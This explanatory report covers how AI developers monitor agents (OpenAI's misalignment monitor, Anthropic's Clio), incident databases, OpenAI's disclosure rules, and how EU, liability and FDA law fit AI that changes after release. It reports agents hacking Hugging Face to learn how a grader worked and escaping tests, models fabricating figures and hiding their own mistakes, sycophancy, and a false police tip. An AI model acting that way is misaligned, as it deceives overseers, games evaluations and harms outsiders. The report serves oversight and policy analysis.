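Monitoring an agent means checking what it does as well as what it writes. OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of interactions with the coding agents it runs internally, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. OpenAI also monitors agents that its customers build. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for programmers, explains that a model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if the agent seems to have misread its instructions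 in a consequential matter, such as deleting data. Because the review happens while the agent works, the agent may have already deleted the data when the monitor stops it.

Coverage depends on how the customer connects to the model. With some connections OpenAI can stop the agent, and with others it can only send an alert. Chat Completions, a widely used interface, isn't covered. The guide warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but it gives no rate for either, so customers can't tell how much to rely on the monitor.

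A classifier detects only what it was built to detect. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding patterns that nobody had asked about, without staff having to read the conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. On about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the known topics with 94% accuracy.

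Clio drew attention to a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked harmful. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had missed some harmful translation requests and raised false alarms about people playing Dungeons & Dragons.

Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. Researchers at Google developed a similar system, Urania, in 2025. It adds differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's conversations can affect the published result.

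Sheahan describes how OpenAI searches for unknown failures by using reasoning models to find conversations in which the user becomes upset. The models explain what ChatGPT did wrong, rate each problem from 0 to 7, and then group the problems into themes. In one case, a user waited for hours after ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The models also rediscovered known differences between versions without being told what to look for. For example, they found that GPT-5 had a cooler tone and made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o.

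Newer models did this job better than older ones, so the method should improve. But a flattered user may stay cheerful throughout a harmful conversation, so a search for worsening moods would miss the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI failed to catch in 2025.

When a classifier or a pattern suggests deliberate misuse, investigators examine the whole account and any others that seem connected to it. They may ban the users, warn victims and publish a threat report, as Anthropic did after criminals and spies used its coding agent. These reports help other companies recognise the same methods. But the reports can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many operations investigators missed.

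Somebody also has to act on an alarm. The late-May sightings at OpenAI led to no effective response for weeks, and Adam Raine's parents allege that the company's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but never ended a conversation.

### Privacy and open-weight copies

Better detection usually requires keeping more of what users write. To recognise that several requests that look innocent form an attack, a company has to store them and connect them to one account. Its staff may then have to read some conversations that a classifier flagged by mistake, and these can include private matters such as illnesses, debts and marriages.

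Companies limit their monitoring in ways that also limit what they can find. Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. Some of OpenAI's business customers have an agreement under which the company does not retain their data, and its monitoring alerts for them may not include a reason. Clio's minimum group size protects individuals, but it can also hide a criminal who works alone. For enforcement, Anthropic therefore lets a restricted group of staff trace Clio's results back to accounts, which removes some of that protection.

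None of these measures works for open-weight copies. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no conversations to classify and no account to close. A business that hosts the copy for others could monitor its users, but someone determined to misuse the model can avoid such businesses.

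Built-in refusals are a poor substitute for limited release and monitoring. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could modify all 21 of the popular open-weight models they tested to get past the safety protections. According to UK AISI, the most important measures include choosing training data carefully and having auditors with full access to the model assess the risk before release.

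### Incident databases

A company that monitors its own product learns mostly from its own mistakes, and public databases are meant to share such lessons more widely. The AI Incident Database, modeled on aviation's records, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a queue where editors review submissions. An accepted incident gets a number, and later reports about the same event go under that number.

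In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. By autumn the numbering had reached 1697.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. It takes articles from a news service called Event Registry and groups those about the same event. An AI model then summarises the event and classifies it. The OECD defines an incident as an event that has already caused harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. The model can also class an article as complementary information, such as a response to an earlier incident, or as unrelated. In early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Most of that difference probably comes from how the two collect their entries.

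Neither total measures how often AI causes harm, because one entry can represent almost any amount of it. OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* combines dozens of articles about millions of images into one event. A police investigation into cheating at a South Korean high school, which the monitor listed on 5 December, is also one event. An entry may also involve no new harm. The monitor created OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) in August from news about a company reorganising its staff.

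Press errors get into the records too. One article in the Grok entry has a headline that credits the New York Times with a figure of up to 4.4 million sexualised images. The Times gave that figure for all the images Grok posted. The monitor still labelled the event correctly, but anyone who used the article to judge the scale of the harm would greatly overestimate it.

Trends are hard to read for a related reason. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

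recorded incidents = number of uses × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

and the database reveals only the left side. Atherton reports 108 new incidents for November 2025 to January 2026, so the 148 for May to July are an increase of 37%. Suppose there were really 5,400 harmful events in each period. If the share that reached the database rose from 2% to 2.74%, the count would rise from 108 to 148 with no change in the amount of harm. A rise in use would have the same effect, even if each use were as safe as before. The numbers also follow the date when editors add an incident, which can be long after it happened.

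The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is no better as a measure of safety, because more articles about stock prices would lower it without preventing any accidents.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database on five levels, across 13 categories of harm. The ratings at least distinguish minor incidents, such as cheating on an exam, from deaths. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that trends are only indicative. The scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

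A more specialised list, *AI Hacking Incidents*, contained 289 reported attacks since 2023 by 17 November 2026, including 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. Of these, 146 were graded as confirmed, and 201 were reported by only one independent publisher. The increase since 2025 is large enough that some of it is probably real, but security companies have also become more interested in finding and announcing such cases. The list may undercount attacks with open-weight models, since providers' usage records, one of the best kinds of evidence, don't exist for them.

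Companies know of many events that never reach these lists. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that incidents involving AI companies' agents number at least in the tens of thousands, most with no known harm outside the companies. A public database would probably not count all of these as incidents. Even so, outsiders probably see only a small share of the events that developers could learn from.

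Incident databases are better used as collections of cases, because a developer can decide to test for a danger without knowing how often it occurs.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Developers have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic praising OpenAI, a competitor, for publishing the account of the long-running model despite "many counter-incentives". OpenAI was less open about another case. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

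SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. According to Gizmodo, two anonymous people had told Reuters that the company learned of it weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

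OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, will take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision to withhold a case can take it to senior leaders.

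The short deadlines therefore apply to the simplest cases. The Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts both affected outsiders, so they would probably have gone on the slowest track, even though outsiders most urgently needed to know about them. OpenAI can publish an early notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if done routinely. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes its voluntary steps will inform shared standards and regulations.

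OpenAI disclosed six incidents alongside the framework. In one, a model could not find the earnings figures a task required, so it made them up. In another, a model in training added instructions to its own notes to hide mistakes. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. The incidents therefore don't show how products behave in public use, but they give other developers specific failures to test for.

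The dates suggest that discovery can take longer than disclosure. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October. If both are right, some of the behaviour went unnoticed for more than four months, and a disclosure deadline can't start until somebody notices. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI cautions that the reports should not be taken to reflect how often misalignment occurs. A company could publish that frequency too, since it knows how many tasks its monitors checked and how many they flagged.

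### The dispute over learning by release

OpenAI defends releasing systems in steps and learning from each one, which it calls iterative deployment, because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Its own history partly supports this argument. Users exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, after it had passed the company's tests, and internal users exposed the long-running model's failures. A developer might have tested for another year and still missed both, because its tests were designed to find other problems.

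Critics object that the people who bear the risk often don't benefit from what the company learns. Someone who gets a new model early may not know that the company is still looking for its faults. Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, complained that the US government had responded to the agents' incidents with no investigation or product recall, which leaves companies to decide how much risk other people should bear.

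The harder objection is that a severe failure may come before the mild ones that would have given warning. Limited access protects people by reducing the number of uses, but this also makes rare failures less likely to appear. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, a trial with 20,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of revealing it, so it will probably first appear after the wide release. A developer can apologise for a rude answer and fix the problem. But if the system gives useful help with a biological weapon, thousands of people may die, and a rollback won't recover the information.

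Supporters can reply that serious accidents usually follow smaller ones, which is why airlines study near misses. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, two months before the break-in, and OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble within weeks, but nobody stopped the agents in time. A company benefits from near misses only if it looks for them and is willing to interrupt its work when it finds one.

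It's also doubtful that the break-in taught anything that couldn't have been learned without it. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Chen blamed both missing controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. To the extent that missing controls were at fault, OpenAI could have learned the lesson from ordinary security practice, without harm to Hugging Face.

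Learning by release seems justified for failures that are fairly common, appear quickly and can be reversed. Sycophancy met the first two conditions and mostly met the third. Emotional dependence does not meet the second, because it develops slowly. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer needs strong evidence before anyone gets access, and needs to limit what the system can reach as well as how many people can use it. OpenAI has moved somewhat towards its critics here, writing in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

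Open-weight releases are the hardest to justify as a way to learn about a model, because the developer cannot monitor what happens afterward or undo the release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject a simple choice between open and closed models and credit open ones with enabling important research. But in a later article, they warn that without substantial progress on safety, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". A developer can still stage such a release by first offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights months later. This would reveal common failures while the developer could still fix them, though people who plan to remove the safeguards would have good reason to wait for the weights.

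## Why rules written for fixed products fit AI poorly

Product safety law developed around products like ladders. A ladder's maker says what it is for, tests a sample, prints a maximum load on the side and sells thousands of identical copies. If a rung breaks, the injured person knows which company to blame. The maker can also predict most misuse, such as standing on the top step, because people have long misused ladders in the same ways.

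Rules written for fixed products assume that a product has a stated purpose, that it doesn't change after its maker tests it, that one company is responsible for it, and that past accidents show how people will misuse it. The EU's AI Act applies the same approach to software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this approach may work for conventional AI but suits agents badly, because their risks change after release and several companies share control of them.

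The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, so no court has decided how they apply to a product that keeps changing.

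### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

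These definitions work well for a system with a single purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for jobs in shops. The company can easily predict that a busy manager will reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications, and it can test how often that would exclude good candidates.

A general assistant has no such boundary. If its maker sells it for "everyday tasks", its purpose probably includes giving advice about a divorce and comparing two job applicants. The Act defines misuse as use outside the purpose, so fewer uses count as misuse when the purpose is broad. The maker can also narrow the purpose on paper by forbidding customers to use the assistant for hiring, while knowing that some will. The Act limits this tactic somewhat, because it defines the purpose by the company's advertising as well as its terms of use.

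Past experience is also a weaker guide for AI systems than for ladders. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. After the company improved the model and the oversight, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, where the journalists presumably tried harder to fool it, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

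### When an update makes a new product

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission's page *Recital 128*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of this rule, gives a change of operating system as an example.

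An exception covers systems that keep learning in use. Changes in their performance do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Without this exception, a fraud detector that retrained every night could need 365 assessments a year.

Whether the exception applies depends heavily on how the provider wrote its first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a vendor that replaces the language model inside its hiring tool with a newer one, which changes the tool's accuracy. If the vendor planned for such replacements and assessed them, it may not need a new assessment, while a competitor that made the same change without a plan might. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their future changes as broadly as the authorities will accept.

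The rule also treats each change separately. Suppose each monthly update to the hiring tool widens the gap between the shares of men and women it shortlists by 0.4 percentage points. Nobody would call one such update substantial, but after a year the gap has grown by 4.8 points. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a large one, but warns that this would mean more work for companies. The paper generally argues for keeping routine updates outside the rule. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that, although the paper's author wrote it independently.

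It can be unclear when a new version has reached the market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to CERRE, if a company tries an updated high-risk system on a few of its users, authorities could treat the trial either as research on the new version or as release of a modified product. The Act provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a test plan and informed consent, but none for general-purpose models.

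### A hospital update that affects other systems

CERRE describes a hypothetical large hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Before surgery, a risk model estimates each patient's chance of dying or having a major complication within 30 days. During the operation, an anaesthesia adviser suggests a dose based partly on that estimate. Afterwards, a ward monitor tracks the patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm sooner for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, which reduces false alarms. A bed planner then uses the monitor's results to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home. Each system passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone.

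The risk model's vendor then retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had included this kind of update in a change control plan, a list of future changes with tests for each, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of the anaesthesia adviser and the ward monitor tested their products with the model's old estimates, and the new ones may be outside the range those tests covered.

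A better estimate could harm a patient, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the hospital treats anyone with a risk above 10% as high-risk. The old model put a fit 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%, and the new one puts it at 8%, which is closer to the truth. The ward monitor now treats her as low-risk, so it sounds an alarm at a heart rate of 130 instead of 110. Its vendor chose 130 after tests on patients the old model rated low-risk, nearly all of whom were young. An 80-year-old's heart may never beat that fast, even when she is seriously ill, so the alarm could stay silent even though the monitor itself has not changed.

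It is hard to say who should have prevented this. The risk model's vendor followed its plan. CERRE points out that the Act gives little guidance on how companies in such a chain should tell one another about changes, so the monitor's vendor may not know about the update. The hospital connected the systems, but it would have to retest the whole chain 48 times a year if all four vendors released monthly updates.

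The Act partly addresses the problem. Its definition of misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must, where relevant, include such interactions in their monitoring after sale. However, monitoring might reveal the fault only after the alarm had failed for several patients. A test of the connected systems could find it earlier, but the rule on substantial modification doesn't make anyone responsible for running one.

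### An assistant that starts to recruit

In CERRE's other case, a company builds a chat assistant on a general-purpose model and does not sell it as a high-risk system. If another company uses the assistant to build a tool that ranks CVs, the law clearly treats that second company as the provider of a high-risk system, even if it did not modify the model, because it changed the assistant's purpose to hiring.

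The law is less clear when an employer gives the assistant to all its staff and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, even though nobody decided to adopt an AI recruitment system. If this use triggered the high-risk rules, many ordinary employers would become providers and have to assess a product they did not build. Otherwise, AI could influence a lot of hiring without any of the checks the Act requires for a purpose-built tool.

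The maker then adds tools and planning so that the assistant can act by itself. If a manager in Lyon asks it to clear her inbox, it might find 200 applications for a vacancy, rank them, and send 190 rejections. The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. But the maker sold the employer an office assistant, and the manager only wanted help with her email. The Act gives the provider's duties to whoever modifies the system's purpose, and in this case no person did. CERRE concludes that the rule is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

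The maker might answer that its terms prohibit using the assistant for hiring. Under the Act, a company that clearly states that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one has no duty to help whoever later becomes the provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps this exemption and specifies that the help otherwise includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A sentence in the terms can therefore remove the maker's duty to help without making the assistant any less likely to reject 190 people. A technical block would protect applicants better, but CERRE notes that companies do not yet know whether, or how far, they must back up a restriction in their terms with safeguards.

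The rule on substantial modification can't help either, because it depends on a comparison with the system as first assessed. For the CV-ranking tool, the first assessment might record that the tool is for shop jobs and that the shares of men and women it shortlists differ by two percentage points. If the difference is six points after an update, a regulator can see that something has gone wrong. The office assistant never had such an assessment, so it has no assessed purpose to compare with its use in hiring, and nobody measured how it ranked applicants before it had tools. To create a baseline, the maker would have to test it for every sensitive use in advance.

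The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models fill part of this gap. Makers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce large-scale risks, and Gardhouse and colleagues report that the voluntary code of practice for these rules requires extensive protection against misuse. But such rules apply to the model rather than the whole product and focus on very large dangers, so they are unlikely to help a rejected applicant in Lyon.

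In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model should become its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. A modification could have a large effect while using far less than that, since many of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1% of the original training computing.

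### The ban on nudification

Lawmakers can avoid some of these difficulties by prohibiting a specific harm, as the EU did with AI systems that "undress" people. The table shows how long the prohibition took after Grok's image editing appeared.

| Date | Event | Days since Grok's feature appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | Musk announces one-click image editing | 0 |
| 7 May 2026 | EU negotiators agree on the law that contains the ban | 129 |
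| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force | 210 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply | 338 |

This was quick for the EU, which took more than three years to turn the AI Act from a proposal into law. Lawmakers were also somewhat lucky, because they could add the ban to a bill already under way. The Commission had proposed that bill, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. Even so, 128 of the 338 days came after the ban became law, to give companies time to prepare.

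The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system for this purpose. Grok is a general tool, so the ban would apply only if the prohibited material were a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if the system lacked adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse and correct reported misuse. Even a ban on one named harm therefore depends on a judgement about what the company should have foreseen.

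Companies had to make that judgement without final guidance. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission's guidelines were still a draft on the day the ban took effect, and the public can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

A rule about a specific harm can also miss a similar one. In January, users flooded X with requests, mostly for pictures of women in bikinis. Such pictures may not show "intimate parts", so the ban might not cover much of the abuse that prompted it. It also doesn't cover fake pictures that humiliate someone without being sexual.

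Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than six million visits from the EU in October. The first day is too early to judge a law with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Still, the site that seemed to have gone was the one operating under an EU country's law, Estonia's, and operators elsewhere may be much harder to reach.

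### The older laws on sexual deepfakes

Much of this conduct was already illegal or regulated when Grok's edit button appeared. A 2011 directive required EU countries to criminalise child sexual abuse material. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on illegal content once they know about it. It also requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The pre-launch duty closely fits Grok's edit button, but Vergnolle found that X's reports never assessed Grok.

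*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) explains why these laws have not stopped sexual deepfakes. The laws apply only after the harm has occurred, and they rely on victims to find and report the images. Their strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU. They also set no fixed deadline for removal, whereas new American and British rules require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

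The researchers searched 200 sites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others had a page in their name that linked to a nudification tool, or an old search result. The older laws had no rule against the tool itself, whereas the new ban can apply before anyone has made an image.

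### What courts mean by foreseeable

Under liability law, unlike product rules, a court decides after harm has occurred whether a company should pay for it. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The court asks what a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated, so a company can still be liable for harm it did not anticipate itself.

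Courts can usually hold someone responsible for harm even if that person could not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, postal workers had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Although nobody would have predicted an explosion, the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

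The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how generally the court describes the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted that about 700 of OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a grader worked. It was much easier to predict that agents with hacking skills might escape from a test and break into someone else's computers, especially after staff saw agents reach the internet in May.

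Courts also consider how much it would have cost to prevent the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring a test would cost $50,000, and that a break-in would cause $20 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $200,000 and the company should pay for the monitoring. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $2,000 and the company may do without it.

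Judges rarely have such exact figures, but the formula shows why estimates of rare failures could matter in court. If the true probability were 50 times the estimated one in 10,000, an error of typical size in the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, the expected loss would be $100,000, and the company should have paid for the monitoring. A court would have to decide whether the company was careless to trust its estimate.

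### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the suit, Bonta blames OpenAI for testing its models in a flawed way and without proper oversight (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

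California was able to sue OpenAI without a law specific to AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the suit uses the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is right, it supports the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety. If enough of those incidents happened before the break-in, it would also be harder to describe the break-in as a surprise.

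According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the safeguards it has strengthened and the reports it has published since July. The first point may help the state as much as the company, because if every major lab knew that agents could misbehave in this way, a reasonable lab would have prepared for it.

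The financial penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled customers were one, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the practices and to change how it works. An order to change how it works could matter more than the penalty, since it would apply to models that OpenAI has not built yet.

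### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to keeping a tiger, where in many places the owner is responsible for anyone the animal hurts, no matter how good the cage was. The idea gained support in October 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months later.

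Strict liability suits unforeseen harm because the victim does not have to prove what the company should have known. Most of that evidence is in the company's own files. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no court has heard of. Suppose a product causes $10 million of harm a year, and a well-known precaution costing $1 million would reduce this to $4 million. Under negligence law, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing for the remaining $4 million, which the victims bear. If its engineers then think of another precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm, using it would save the company a net $1 million under strict liability but nothing under negligence law.

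Negligence law can discourage a company from looking for problems, because a record that staff knew about one is damaging evidence. Such a record matters less when the company has to pay whether or not staff knew.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It might not work partly because a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes a $500 billion disaster, it can pay at most 2% of the damage, so the threat of liability is far too weak to deter the worst risks. Compulsory insurance could help, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

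Under strict liability, the developer of an open-weight model would be liable for copies it cannot see or withdraw, and might stop publishing models. Some supporters of strict liability would welcome that for dangerous models, but it would also end a lot of harmless research. A developer that has to pay for the mistakes of a law firm's chatbot built on its model may prefer to run the legal service itself, so that it can control how people use the model.

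Foreseeability also matters under strict liability. A tiger's owner is strictly liable when it bites someone, but usually not when someone trips over it while it is asleep, because strict liability covers only the dangers distinctive to tigers. Courts would have to decide which dangers are distinctive to AI, and there is no short list of them for a general-purpose model.

The EU is about to try a milder version. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a revised directive on product liability that treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers are liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that come from updates under their control. This fits changing products much better than a rule that covers only the version first sold. But victims must still show that a defect caused their injury. Makers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect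 with the scientific knowledge of the time, so the directive may not cover some of the least foreseeable failures.

### Whether general duties adapt by themselves

Someone could object that the law already has a rule that never needs updating, which Bonta put as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." Such a duty applies to a new tool on the day it appears.

*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by an American appeals court, is a good precedent for this view. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. No law required radios, and most owners did not provide them. The court held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that tested hacking agents without a monitor.

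Plaintiffs are already using old law this way. *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Scientific American essay by a plaintiff in a federal lawsuit, argues that ordinary product liability covers badly designed AI systems. Florida's suit over ChatGPT also alleges a public nuisance, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. In September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the company "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

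Grok allows a rough comparison of how quickly regulators could act under general laws and under a specific ban. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026 and the Commission opened its own two weeks later, both under general laws on online platforms. Both cases started more than ten months before the nudification ban applied, but neither had finished by early December. The threat of a case may bring changes before the case ends, since X announced its main restrictions on Grok two days after Ofcom acted. X was also under heavy public pressure by then, so it is hard to know how much the regulators contributed.

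Court cases can take far longer. Californian local governments began a public nuisance suit over lead paint in 2000, and the manufacturers settled in 2019 for $305 million. An AI company could replace its main model dozens of times in 19 years. The outcome of such suits is also uncertain. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance law to a manufacturer of opioid painkillers, although other courts had been more willing.

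A general duty also gives a company little guidance before release. "Proper safeguards" could mean 1,000 tests or a million. They could include a monitor that stops an agent or one that only sends an alert. In CERRE's hospital example, everyone has a duty of care, but each vendor can sincerely believe that somebody else will test the connected systems. If a patient died, a court could divide the blame among them, but the systems would still have gone untested.

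The objection is right about what general duties cover, but much weaker on whether those duties prevent harm. Courts usually find reasonable care easier to judge when they have a detailed standard. After a car accident, for instance, a judge can compare the driver's speed with the limit. There is no comparable figure for how soon a company must retest an AI assistant after giving it a new tool.

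## Rules that allow for changes after approval

Regulators can approve a product's future changes together with the product. Medical devices are the best-developed example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Makers usually have to apply again before changing it significantly. AI software changes far more often than a hip implant, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the change control plan, which lets it approve planned changes in advance. Congress gave the plan a legal basis in December 2022.

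A company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make any change the plan describes without another application, provided it follows the plan's method.

### The three parts of a change control plan

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. In both versions, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

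The description should list a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The FDA's examples include retraining the model on more data, accepting images from new makes of scanner, and improving results for a patient group that was scarce in the original data. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether all hospitals will receive the same version.

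The protocol sets out how the company will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass mark in advance, so the company can't lower the standard after a disappointing result. It also covers how the company will tell users about the update and watch for new problems, and when it will return devices to the previous version.

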